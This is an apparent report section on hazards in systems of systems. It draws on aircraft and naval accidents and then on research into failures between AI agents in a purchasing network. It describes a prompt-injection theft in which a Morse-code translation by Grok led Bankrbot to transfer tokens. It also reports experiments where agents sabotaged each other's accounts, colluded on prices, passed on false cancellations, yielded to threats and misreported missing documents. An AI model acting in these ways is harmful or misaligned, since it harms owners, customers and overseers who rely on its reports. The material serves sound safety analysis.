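The Tupolev's crew had a few seconds to choose between the two instructions, but the controller knew only about his own, because TCAS advice reached the ground only if a crew reported it. Controllers in Karlsruhe, across the border, saw the danger on their own warning system and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich, but maintenance work had disabled the phone lines. The work had also removed the visual collision warning from the Zurich controller's radar screen. He was working two consoles while his colleague rested, which Skyguide had tolerated at night for years.

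TCAS worked as designed, and the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed it. The controller's instruction, though late, would probably also have worked if it had been the only one. The Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the moment of the collision, so it would have been well below a Boeing that had stayed level. But the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided.

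The crews lacked a clear rule on whether TCAS or the controller took precedence. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, concluded in its 2004 report that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as one of the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional aid. Other guidance warned pilots never to manoeuvre against TCAS advice.

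The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN body that sets aviation standards, changed its rules in November 2003. Pilots must now follow TCAS even if a controller has told them to do the opposite. Once a crew reports that it is following TCAS, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the crew reports that the conflict is over. TCAS has precedence because it updates more often than a controller's radar and coordinates the two aircraft directly. A rule giving controllers precedence would not have prevented this collision. The controller had instructed only the Tupolev's crew, who obeyed him, and the Boeing's crew had only TCAS advice to follow, so both aircraft would still have descended. Engineers later revised the TCAS software so that it reverses its advice more readily when one aircraft isn't complying.

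The accident doesn't fit neatly into any of Redmond's five kinds of hazard. The closest is an interoperability hazard, in which the receiver misunderstands a message, but the Tupolev's crew understood both messages. The problem was how they ranked them. An analyst checking one connection at a time could have approved the crew's links to the controller and to TCAS, and missed the conflict between them. So when a system takes instructions from more than one source, the analyst should study the sources together.

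### The collision near Reagan National Airport, 2025

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on an evaluation flight and a regional airliner collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes how each crew came to have incomplete information about the situation.

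One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, on separate radio frequencies, so the two crews couldn't hear each other. The airliner was approaching runway 1 from the south when the controller asked its crew to circle to runway 33 instead, on a path that crossed the helicopter's route. The controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner when it was still 6.5 nautical miles away and its lights were among those of several other aircraft. The instructor pilot replied that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, which makes the pilot responsible for keeping clear. But radio reception in the helicopter was poor, and the crew never heard that the airliner was heading for a different runway.

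Twenty seconds before impact, the controller again asked the helicopter's crew whether they had the airliner in sight and told them to pass behind it. One of the helicopter's pilots happened to press the transmit button for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the instruction to pass behind. The instructor again said he had the traffic in sight, but the NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified the airliner. The airliner's crew saw the helicopter about one second before the collision.

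Several pieces of equipment had worked as designed. TCAS alerted the airliner's crew to traffic but gave no instruction to manoeuvre, because its designers had disabled such instructions at low altitude. The helicopter's altimeters could be wrong by an amount within their design tolerance. The Army hadn't made sure its pilots understood how those errors could add up, and the crew was flying above the route's 200-foot limit. The helicopter also carried a tablet that could have warned the crew 48 seconds ahead, but pilots didn't usually watch the tablets on these low routes, and their helmets couldn't receive the tablet's audio.

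In Redmond's terms, this was mainly a resource hazard, since the route and the runway approach shared airspace. The blocked instruction was an interface hazard that removed one of the last chances to avoid the collision. Keeping to the altitude limit would not have made the route safe. In an urgent report of March 2025, the NTSB calculated that a helicopter at 200 feet could be as little as 75 feet below an airliner descending to runway 33. Most of the Army pilots investigators interviewed had wrongly assumed that staying at or below the limit would keep them clear of airliners.

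There had been warnings for years. In the same urgent report, the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024, about 13 a day, when a helicopter and a commercial aircraft near the airport came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those occasions, about one a fortnight, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

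Several organisations held parts of this evidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which designed the route and ran the control tower, had aircraft position data, and its controllers had repeatedly raised concerns. The Army had evidence that its helicopters regularly exceeded the route's altitude limits, but it had not fully set up the safety management system that should have detected this. Airline staff and controllers filed reports through separate programmes. The final NTSB report describes five civilian reporting programmes, separate Army reports and three sources of position data.

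Sharing data is only part of the answer. The NTSB listed poor sharing and analysis of data among the contributing factors, but its statement of probable cause put the FAA's own conduct first. The FAA had placed the route close to the approach path, had not reviewed it regularly as its rules required, and had not acted on recommendations. It had the most authority over the route and already had enough information to see the danger. Sharing would probably have helped the Army and the airlines more, because they could have changed their own procedures without waiting for the FAA.

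The FAA removed that stretch of the route from its charts about six weeks after the collision. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* makes 50 new recommendations, two of which deal directly with the scattered warnings. One is for the FAA to define close encounters objectively and keep a public database of them. Without a common definition, two organisations can disagree about whether the same traffic contains any near misses. The other is for a process to tell everyone involved about a near miss while the relevant data still exist.

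### The cruiser Gettysburg and its own side's jets, 2024

The US Navy cruiser Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. On the night of 21 December 2024 (GMT), the cruiser's crew fired missiles at two of the carrier's F/A-18 jets as they came in to land. The first missile destroyed one jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second missed the other by one or two aircraft lengths.

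The carrier had launched strikes against Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg expected. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. This surprised the cruiser's captain, who questioned it with his superiors. As the last jets returned, people aboard the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. They had the two jets marked as "unknown" and then mistook them for cruise missiles.

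Unlike the equipment in the Black Hawk case, the equipment that should have identified the jets was plainly faulty. Link 16, the data network that lets ships and aircraft share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's IFF had been failing for weeks. Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide*, an Indian Air Force officer's commentary on the published investigation, reports an average of eleven IFF faults a day in the previous week and five in the last five hours. The crew didn't report those five upwards, so the carrier group's staff didn't know how little the cruiser could see. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the cruiser's watch changed while the jets were returning and that the new operators didn't know about the IFF fault either. They could easily have taken the lack of a friendly reply as a sign that the jets weren't friendly, when it was really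 a sign of the fault on their own ship.

Better information was spread among other people, who didn't put it together. The pilot of the first jet had already checked in with the carrier for landing. Aboard the carrier, the group's legal officer noticed friendly markings on what the cruiser's crew had called a missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' conclusion that watch crews across the group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident".

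Two features of the command arrangements made that harder. Shukla points out that an officer on the carrier controlled the defending fighters while an officer on the cruiser controlled the missiles. The group also worked by "command by negation", in which subordinates could act unless a superior intervened. This saves time when superiors can see what is happening, but it also lets subordinates go ahead when superiors can't.

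The failing IFF makes this an interface hazard, since a fault aboard the cruiser led to the loss of a jet. But much of the danger came from recent changes, which is characteristic of Redmond's reconfiguration hazards. The watch had just changed and the jets had new tasks. The cruiser had rejoined the group only three days earlier, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, and had spent just seven of the previous 45 days with it. The Navy treats this lack of shared training as important in its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). It also mentions a lack of "forceful backup", its term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake.

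TWZ reports that the Navy found the same IFF problem on other ships, spent over $55 million correcting it and related faults, and started 15 training initiatives. Shukla would go further and put airspace control and air defence under a single authority. That is possible in a navy, where one admiral already commands both ships, but it would not help the purchasing network, whose five owners have no common superior. A common superior also isn't enough on its own, because the admiral could have stopped the firing and didn't.

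### Patterns to look for

These accidents differ in technology, country and decade, but an analyst can list patterns that recur across them. The last column contains a question about the purchasing network based on each pattern.

| Pattern | Where it appeared | Question for the purchasing network |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting authority: two sources can give one receiver opposite instructions, with no agreed rule of precedence | Überlingen | If the purchasing manager cancels an order while the buying agent is confirming it, which message does the selling agent follow? |
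| Divided responsibility: each party thinks a check is someone else's job | Black Hawks (tracking helicopters); Gettysburg (jets and missiles) | Who checks for duplicate orders: the manufacturer, the supplier or the bank? |
| Different pictures of the same situation | All four | Can the buying agent list an order as cancelled while the carrier still has a lorry booked for it? |
| Silence that someone reads as an answer | Black Hawks and Gettysburg (no IFF reply); Gettysburg (no order to stop) | What does the selling agent do if the buying agent never replies to a quote? |
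| Local adaptation: people change a procedure to save effort, and it works until conditions change | Black Hawks (no handover); Überlingen (one controller at night); Reagan National (routine reliance on visual separation) | Do staff split large orders to stay under the €50,000 approval limit? |
| Change in one part without the others | Black Hawks (radios); Gettysburg (new watch, new tasks for the jets) | What happens to an open order when the supplier updates its agent? |
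| Safeguards that interact | Überlingen (controller and TCAS); Black Hawks (a separate frequency as a safety measure) | If the buying agent holds orders after a jump in the copper price, and the selling agent withdraws quotes after an hour, can the factory run out of wire? |
| Warnings that nobody combines or acts on | Black Hawks (pilots' complaints); Reagan National; Gettysburg (IFF faults) | Who would see both a disputed invoice at the supplier and a reversed payment at the bank? |

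The row on safeguards is the easiest to neglect, because people tend to add safeguards one at a time, each in response to a particular worry. In the purchasing network, the hold and the expiry of quotes are both sensible precautions, but together they could stop every order from going through. During a week of unstable copper prices, the buying agent might hold each order until its quote expired, then ask for a new quote and begin again.

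### Hindsight and famous accidents

The list comes from accidents whose outcome everyone knows, which makes it look more reliable than it is. Investigators of the Black Hawk shootdown identified more than 130 mistakes, according to an Air Force official whom Leveson and colleagues cite. People must have made many of those mistakes on other days without harm, so it helps to check how often each one had happened before. AWACS crews routinely kept helicopters with the first controller, so that habit can't explain the accident without the unusually deep flight.

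Hindsight also makes warnings seem clearer, and the time to decide seem longer, than they were. Task & Purpose reports that investigators found the admiral should have stopped the Gettysburg from firing at the second jet. But he had only about 40 seconds between the two launches to learn of the first mistake, believe it and get an order through. The investigators may still be right, since the group had more time before the first launch, but an analyst shouldn't design a safeguard that depends on anyone reacting so fast.

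Testimony can be unreliable. The F-15 pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide, and their explanations immediately after the shootdown differed significantly from those they gave a week later. The lead pilot had also forgotten to turn on the tape that would have recorded what he saw. Air Force Times notes that the Navy blacked out many of the investigators' conclusions in the Gettysburg case before publication.

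The more serious weakness is how the cases were selected. All four accidents are well known because people died or because a navy shot down its own jet. Most organisations probably have some divided responsibilities and a few informal shortcuts, and most of them don't have disasters. Shukla compares the Gettysburg case with a US Patriot battery's destruction of a British Tornado in 2003, presumably choosing the earlier case because it was so similar: both involved suspected IFF trouble, unrealistic training and a crew with a poor view of the airspace. To learn how much a pattern raises the risk, someone would have to count how often it occurs in networks that run safely, and these investigations were not designed to do that. An analyst can therefore use the list to decide where to look, but not to estimate the probability of an accident.

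The famous accidents also differ from purchasing by agents in that they involved aircraft, happened within minutes, and had people making the last decisions. Losses that build up over months, such as small overpayments, are missing from the list because nobody holds public inquiries into them.

Near misses make up for part of this, because there are many more of them. In January 2001, 17 months before Überlingen, a Japanese controller and TCAS gave a crew opposite instructions, and two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other. About 100 people were hurt in the evasive manoeuvre, but nobody died, and the event revealed the conflict between the two safeguards. The equivalents in the purchasing network are duplicate orders that a clerk catches, reversed payments and lorries that arrive for cancelled loads. The manufacturer can start recording its own near misses immediately, and can ask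 the supplier and the carrier to agree on what counts as a near miss.

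## What failures have been observed between AI agents

People made the decisions in all four aircraft accidents, so those cases don't show whether AI agents fail in similar ways. Most of the direct evidence about agents dates from 2025 and 2026 and consists of a few incidents in real use, a larger number of experiments, and scenarios that researchers have imagined. An incident proves that a failure can happen outside a laboratory. An experiment can show how and how often a failure happens, but only under conditions that the researchers chose. An imagined scenario can help analysts decide which failures to look for, though those failures may never have happened.

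### A theft through two companies' agents

On 4 May 2026, a user of the social network X took 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB from a wallet without having its private key, the secret code that normally authorises a transfer. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000. The theft worked through two agents that different companies run. Grok is an AI model that replies to posts on X. Bankrbot moves cryptocurrency on instructions that it receives in posts, and it had access to Grok's wallet. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* and CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* give the reported sequence:

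1. The user sent Grok's wallet a digital membership card for Bankrbot's club, which apparently unlocked larger transfers.
2. The user posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it.
3. Grok posted the translation in public. It was an instruction to Bankrbot to send the tokens to the user.
4. Bankrbot treated Grok's post as an order from the wallet's holder and sent them.

ThreatCluster's *Panewslab AI Exploit Drains $175K from Grok Wallet via Morse Code Injection* reports that 80% of the money was returned, while MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that all of it was.

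Translating Morse code is harmless, and Bankrbot is meant to carry out a wallet holder's orders. The loss occurred because Bankrbot treated the other agent's translation as an instruction. A thief arranged this deliberately, but the same confusion could arise by accident. In the purchasing network, the selling agent might quote a line from last month's order ("collect 400 kg on Friday") to settle a question about packaging, and the carrier's booking agent might mistake it for a new order and reserve a lorry.

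Other prominent incidents are less informative about connections between agents with different owners. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reviews three from the previous year, and in each one the agents that worked together had a single operator. There may well be more cases like the Grok theft. That theft happened in public posts, but a company that loses money to a duplicated order has little reason to announce it.

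### Failures inside one owner's team

Experiments supply far more data. Researchers run a group of agents on a task, keep the trace (the full record of messages and actions), and work out what went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, produced the catalogue that later studies usually start from. They drew up 14 kinds of failure from a close reading of 150 traces, then applied the list to 1,642 traces from seven popular frameworks for building teams of agents. The failures fell into three groups:

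- **System design, 44.2%:** for example, an agent repeats a finished step or has no rule for when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents, 32.3%:** for example, an agent ignores what another has told it, or guesses when it should ask.
- **Verification, 23.5%:** for example, the team stops too early or checks its result badly.

Only the middle group, about a third of the failures, clearly concerns interaction between agents. The failures in the largest group come from how one developer set up the team, and that developer could correct them. Nobody designed the purchasing network as a whole, so there is no reason to expect the same proportions there.

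A catalogue of failures, like a list of famous accidents, doesn't show whether the same mistakes are just as common in runs that end well. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. Their agents debated questions in medicine, finance, coding and other subjects over several rounds. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had gone beyond one round. In 94.9% of these longer failures, the agents did not recover from a mistake, for example because they ignored a correction. In 83.4%, the way they reached agreement was flawed.

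The researchers then examined 500 debates that had ended with the right answer, and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. Some errors were much more typical of failed debates than others:

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Faulty reasoning was equally common in both, so finding it in a trace does little to predict how the debate will end. Part of the difference in the other rows follows almost by definition, since a group that drops a wrong view is more likely to finish with the right answer. Even so, the comparison suggests that analysts should spend less time on agents' individual mistakes and more on whether anything would correct them.

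Pitre and colleagues also found that letting the agents look things up cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. Their agents ran on freely downloadable models, some very small, so the best models of late 2026 probably fail less often.

Another reason the percentages in these studies are rough is that AI models did much of the labelling. Pitre and colleagues found that their automatic labels matched human ones fairly well, scoring 0.84 out of 1 for the detailed categories. But in tests for *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for evaluating teams of agents, different AI judges disagreed about why the same run had failed. The method in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) derives categories from a system's own traces instead of using a fixed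 list. On one benchmark, these categories matched experts' labels better than the benchmark's hand-made list did. The manufacturer could do this with its buying agent's logs, but it would need the other owners' logs to see both sides of a misunderstanding.

Agents with the same owner can still work together poorly or have conflicting goals. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that cooperating coding agents did much worse than one agent given the same total workload. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave three agents conflicting tasks on one shared machine, such as converting the same code into different programming languages. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's programs. In some runs, they exchanged messages about their instructions, found that these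 conflicted, and stopped escalating. Because the researchers set up the conflict and gave the agents administrator rights, the experiment shows how such a conflict can develop but not how often one would arise in ordinary work.

### Agents that work for different people

Two studies from autumn 2026 come closer to a system of systems, because each agent in them works for a different person or organisation. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, from legal work to contract negotiation. Each agent had its own documents, passwords and private instructions in a sealed environment, and could reach the others only by message. The agents ran on recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The paper sorts their failures into 20 kinds.

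No agent in any run went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. Some agents had contradictory evidence and still did nothing useful with it. For example, a shopper's agent received a merchant's message that an item would be back in stock in 18 days, along with a warehouse list that showed units available. It noted the contradiction but abandoned the purchase anyway. Checks happened only when the researchers had built them into the exchange, for instance as an automatic comparison of two files.

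Agents also failed to ask each other for information. Whether the lead agent contacted the others depended mostly on how the task was worded. If the task named a document that another agent held, the lead agent usually requested it. If not, it often wrote a report stating that the document was "not provided" without asking any of the other agents, even though it had a directory of them. A reader would reasonably conclude that the document didn't exist. This resembles the silences in the Black Hawk and Gettysburg cases, except that here the lead agent never sent the question.

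When one agent passed work to another, limits such as a price ceiling, a cap on renewals or an approval requirement sometimes became narrower or broader, or disappeared. In the purchasing network, the manufacturer might tell its buying agent to pay at most €9 a kilogram including delivery, and the agent might ask for quotes "at up to €9 a kilogram". The supplier could then quote €9 plus delivery, which meets the request but exceeds the manufacturer's limit.

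An acceptable result, such as a paid invoice, is weak evidence that the agents behind it dealt with each other safely. In a dispute about a failed service, the customer's agent and the vendor's agent filed the same $24,000 settlement, which passed all ten of the researchers' checks on the outcome. But the vendor's agent had revealed confidential information about the cause of the failure. In another set of negotiations, 73 of 175 valid contracts matched on both sides but left out terms that would have made at least one side better off without making the other worse off.

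Shekkizhar and colleagues relied heavily on automatic labelling, and people checked the most important labels. They claim to show which failures occur, but not how often.

In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler task and measured it more exactly. A professor's agent had to arrange one group meeting with the agents of up to seven teaching assistants. In the runs below, the professor's agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and the others used GPT-5.4. The researchers varied whether the professor's agent kept a separate record of its conversation with each assistant or one record of all the conversations, and they ran each arrangement ten times.

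| Number of assistants | Success with separate records | Success with one record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 90% |
| 7 | 0% | 90% |

With separate records, the professor's agent answered each assistant without access to what the others had told it. Some runs continued without agreement, and in others the assistants received different times for the same meeting. An engineer who read only one of those conversations might have found nothing wrong. Using a single record largely solved the problem, although it helped less when every agent used GPT-5.4. But with the single record, when the professor's agent arranged individual meetings with students, it sent some of them news about meetings that didn't concern them.

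Even two agents could waste many messages. When both used GPT-5.4, they exchanged an average of 162 messages for one meeting between a student and the professor, because they kept thanking and acknowledging each other after booking it.

Chugh and colleagues also tested deception by having one side tell its agent, falsely, that a commitment in the other side's calendar had been cancelled. The agent passed this on. When all the agents used GPT-5.4, the receiving agent acted on the claim in every run. When one used Claude Opus 4.8, the deception worked in 20% or 30% of runs, depending on whether the student or the professor was the deceiver. These results don't show which model is safer, because the researchers had refined the deception on GPT-5.4.

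*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a less controlled test, in which six agents were given email accounts, a chat server and their own virtual machines, and twenty researchers were invited to try to break them over two weeks. One researcher told two agents to answer each other's posts and add a question each time. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book. The text would have cost little, but one agent had also set up a background job to check for new messages indefinitely. In another test, one agent mistook its own posts for those of a second copy of itself and published its source code to compare the two. The confusion ended without outside help after about six minutes. In a third test, ten emails with large attachments were enough to stop the email server from working, without any conversation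 between agents.

None of these experiments meets Maier's criteria for a system of systems. The researchers gave the agents separate principals, private information and sometimes opposed interests, but one team could read every log and stop every agent. No outside company replaced a model halfway through or refused to explain a message. The studies by Cemri et al. and Pitre et al. together covered about 4,850 traces from teams with one owner and a common task. Shekkizhar et al. partly simulated separate ownership in about 2,500 more runs. Only the Grok and Bankrbot theft involved agents actually run by different companies.

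The missing conditions would probably make failures worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, gives two reasons: agents from different organisations may never have been designed or tested to work together, and an error can pass from one organisation to another without either being able to trace it. These expectations are sensible, but the framework supports them with argument rather than measurements.

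### Risks that researchers have imagined

Since observations are so few, researchers have also tried to map what could go wrong before it does. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort failures by what the agents are trying to achieve and whether people want them to cooperate. The purchasing examples here are invented:

- Miscoordination: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. The buying and selling agents both need the wire to leave on Friday, but each leaves it to the other to book the lorry.
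- Conflict: agents with different goals fail to cooperate. The two agents hold out for a better price until the factory runs out of wire.
- Collusion: agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete. The selling agents of two rival suppliers keep their prices high.

They add seven factors that can lead to any of these: private information, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, difficulties with commitment and trust, new goals or abilities that emerge in a group, and security weaknesses. The failed group meetings in the scheduling experiment were an example of miscoordination caused by private information, since all the agents wanted a meeting but none could see the others' calendars.

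This scheme sorts failures by motive, whereas Redmond's sorts them by the route the harm takes. An analyst can use both on the same event. The double booking of a lorry might be miscoordination under this scheme and an interface hazard under Redmond's. The motive matters when choosing a remedy, because better communication can fix miscoordination but may make collusion easier.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines risks that could damage a large part of society. It constructs two scenarios, one about social welfare and one about a smart grid, an electricity network in which software continually adjusts supply and demand. The smart-grid scenario contains four patterns: trading agents follow each other, agents keep prices high without an explicit agreement, prices become chaotic when different kinds of agent interact, and agents develop their own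 signals. This scenario draws on existing research but does not describe events on a real grid.

The first pattern is herding. In a simplified example with invented details, thousands of households each have a battery and an agent that buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive.

1. A forecast of a cold evening leads many of the agents to buy in the afternoon.
2. Their purchases raise the price.
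3. The agents' forecasting software treats the rise as a sign of further rises, so they buy more.
4. Once the batteries are full, buying stops and the price slips.
5. The software now predicts a fall. The agents sell together, and the price drops much further.

Each agent has followed its owner's instructions, but the grid has had to handle a surge in demand and then a surge in supply. Darius and colleagues use an existing classification of emergent behaviour that explains why this is unstable. The agents' actions change the market, the market changes the agents' actions, and each change reinforces the last. A stable system also has feedback that counteracts changes. A rule that spread each battery's purchases over several hours would provide some of this feedback.

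A scenario like this raises a possibility that an analyst could miss by looking only at one company's connections. The manufacturer is too small to move the price of copper, but a thousand buying agents that respond in the same way to the same price service might move it. The scenario can't be used to estimate how likely such herding is.

### How the failures fit the older hazard types

Redmond's five kinds of emergent hazard came from missile defence, so applying them to AI agents is a fair test of how general the categories are. The table lists some of the observed failures under the closest category. All except the first come from experiments.

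| Observed failure | Nearest older type | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Bankrbot treats a translation as an order | Interoperability | Well, apart from the thief |
| A price limit disappears when an agent passes on a task | Interface | Well |
| Large emails overload a shared server | Resource | Well |
| New agents join a team, and requests that used to reach the right agent no longer do | Reconfiguration | Well |
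| Agents on one machine shut down each other's programs | Proximity or resource | Partly, because the interference is deliberate |
| Assistants receive different times for one meeting | Interface | Partly, because each conversation looks sound by itself |
| An agent acts on a false claim that a meeting is cancelled | Interface | Badly, because the receiver understands the message as the sender intended |
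| Agents agree to keep prices high | None | Badly, because nothing has malfunctioned |

Interoperability hazards carry over most easily to AI agents. In both the mismatched bearings and the Morse code theft, the receiver gave a message a meaning it should not have. Ordinary language leaves more room for such misreadings, but a separate field marking each message as a quotation, a question or an instruction would remove some ambiguity.

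Resource hazards also carry over to AI agents, though some of the resources are new. Redmond's drones ran out of radio bandwidth, whereas agents can use up server space, paid access to a model, or the attention of the people who review their requests. A cap on messages per task easily limits endless acknowledgements, and the buying agent's owner can impose one without anyone's permission.

Reconfiguration hazards may be more common than the experiments suggest, because researchers usually keep models and instructions fixed during a run so that they can compare results. In the purchasing network, both can change during operation. Shekkizhar and colleagues did see requests go astray when new agents joined a growing team.

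Collusion doesn't fit the older scheme because an analyst who looks for faults in the connection between agents will find none. Each message arrives on time and means what the sender intended, and the agents' owners may even be pleased with the result. The loss falls on a customer outside the exchange. The evidence that agents collude is mixed. In the experiments by Shekkizhar and colleagues, some buyers' models colluded in almost every market when their instructions encouraged it, others refused, and none colluded without encouragement. But training can produce collusion without such instructions. Anderson reports that Claude formed cartels in a simulated market, and that a later model trained without certain business and competition exercises did not. For the purchasing network, the practical step is to add "customers pay more than they would under competition" to the list of losses, so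 that the analysis covers outsiders even when every connection works.

Manipulation is harder to classify. Lies could be grouped with mistaken messages under interface hazards, as failures of the sender, but the two need different prevention. Better training or equipment would help an aircraft's crew send the right coordinates, but a sender who profits from a false statement has no reason to correct it. Checking the format won't help either, because a false cancellation looks exactly like a true one. Pressure can also work without a false statement. Chugh and colleagues had a student's agent threaten to report the professor for discrimination unless the professor's agent moved an existing commitment. The pressure changed the decision in 30% of runs with GPT-5.4 alone and 10% with the mixed models.

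Redmond's missile defence network belongs to one side in a conflict, so he could reasonably assume that its members intend their messages to be true. The manufacturer and the supplier both want to complete the sale, but they want different prices. If the selling agent writes that another customer will take the last of the wire in ten minutes, the buying agent has to allow that this may be false. The analyst should therefore note, for each connection, what the sender could gain if the receiver believed something untrue, and which independent source could check the sender's claims.

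A rule can sometimes remove the gain from deception. In sealed-bid auctions that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran, the contract went to the highest authorised bid whatever the bidders told each other, and deceptive agents lost to honest ones that bid their full value. The manufacturer could apply the same idea as a buyer by inviting sealed quotes from several suppliers and having its agent ignore any message about rival customers.

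## Checking each connection with guide words

Past accidents and experiments suggest which connections need the closest attention, but an analyst who examines only those will miss hazards elsewhere. A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, examines every connection in the same way. Chemical engineers developed it to examine a plant one pipe or vessel at a time. A team states what should happen at each point, then uses a fixed list of prompts, called guide words, to identify what might happen instead. In a cooling system, the guide word "none" applied to "flow" gives the deviation "no flow". The team records the possible causes and consequences of each deviation on a worksheet, with any changes it recommends. The international guide to the method, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), covers a study from preparation to follow-up.

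For messages between systems, Redmond borrows 13 guide words from earlier research on software: none, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, omission, commission, early, late, coarse incorrect and subtle incorrect. Most have their everyday meanings. "Commission" means that a system sends something it shouldn't have sent. "Subtle incorrect" means that a value is wrong but nobody can detect the error.

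HAZOP can find some hazards that a list of broken parts would miss. Downes and Chung, in *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, repeat an earlier observation that HAZOP considers hypothetical departures from the designers' intent, whereas failure analysis traces the effects of known behaviour. But Redmond notes that HAZOP takes a lot of time, considers only one deviation at a time, and can overlook hazards if the team chooses its guide words badly.

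### One system at a time

Redmond thought it impractical to apply HAZOP by hand to a whole system of systems, because the team would have to analyse every possible arrangement of the constituents. His interface hazard analysis applies the guide words to each constituent separately and leaves a computer to combine the results:

1. List every system that may take part.
2. Record how each pair of systems could connect, whether or not they are connected today.
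3. Agree on the guide words and on a standard name for every message.
4. List the mishaps that each system can suffer.
5. Apply every guide word to every input of each system, and record which faulty inputs would cause a mishap or a faulty output.
6. Apply every guide word to every output, and record which faulty outputs could result from a fault inside the system.
7. Start from each mishap and work backwards. Find the faulty input that causes it, then a connected system that could send that input, and continue until the chain reaches an internal fault or becomes too improbable to matter.

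In step 5, the analyst ignores whether any other system could send the faulty input. This keeps each system's records independent, so when one system changes, the analyst only has to edit that system's records and run the search again. If the network has several owners, each could also analyse their own system without seeing inside the others.

The owners would still have to agree on names. Redmond warns that the search can miss a hazard if "Target Location" in one system's records is "Location of Target" in another's. The search could also match names that mean different things. If the carrier used "delivery date" for the day the wire leaves the supplier and the manufacturer used it for the day the wire arrives, the computer would match the two and nobody would notice the difference.

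A bigger gap is that the search can miss hazards that arise when a receiver misreads a correct message. In the example of the ship and the aircraft with mismatched bearings, the ship's records would list a wrong bearing as something that can send a missile astray. But the aircraft's records would contain no matching fault, because its bearings are correct by its own convention. The search would find no cause to link to the wrong bearing, so it wouldn't report the hazard. This isn't a mistake on Redmond's part, since he designed the procedure for interface hazards and says that other kinds need other techniques. The gap matters more for AI agents, which can easily misread each other's correct messages. A simple remedy is to keep every dangerous input on the list, even when no sender seems able to cause it, and to check what each sender means by its message.

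### The missile defence case

To try out the procedure, Redmond wrote a program and applied it to a simplified version of the US Ballistic Missile Defense System, with 11 constituents that included sensors, weapons and a command centre. He made up the data based on each system's role and says they may not match its real performance. The program found 364 interface hazards.

One of them begins with a false alarm on an aircraft and ends with an injury at a radar. The search works backwards:

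- **The mishap:** radiation from the sea-based radar harms someone. The radar's records show that an unintended command to track a target can cause this.
- **The command:** the command centre's records show that it may send such a command if it receives a false report of a target.
- **The report:** the records for the airborne laser, a Boeing 747 that also carries sensors for detecting launches, show that a fault on board can produce a false report.

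An engineer who studied only the laser would probably see a false alarm as a nuisance, while one who studied only the radar would know that an unexpected command was dangerous but not where it might come from.

Redmond rates the three links as remote, probable and occasional, and the whole chain as remote. On the military scale he uses, those three words mean chances below 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. Multiplying them gives a chance below one in a million, which the same scale calls improbable. His rating for the chain is higher because his published ratings follow the most cautious of the four tables he offers for combining such words, and that table rounds up at each step. The result also depends on the order, since the same table gives "improbable" for the chain if an analyst combines the last two links first. The ratings can help sort a long list, but small differences between them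 mean little.

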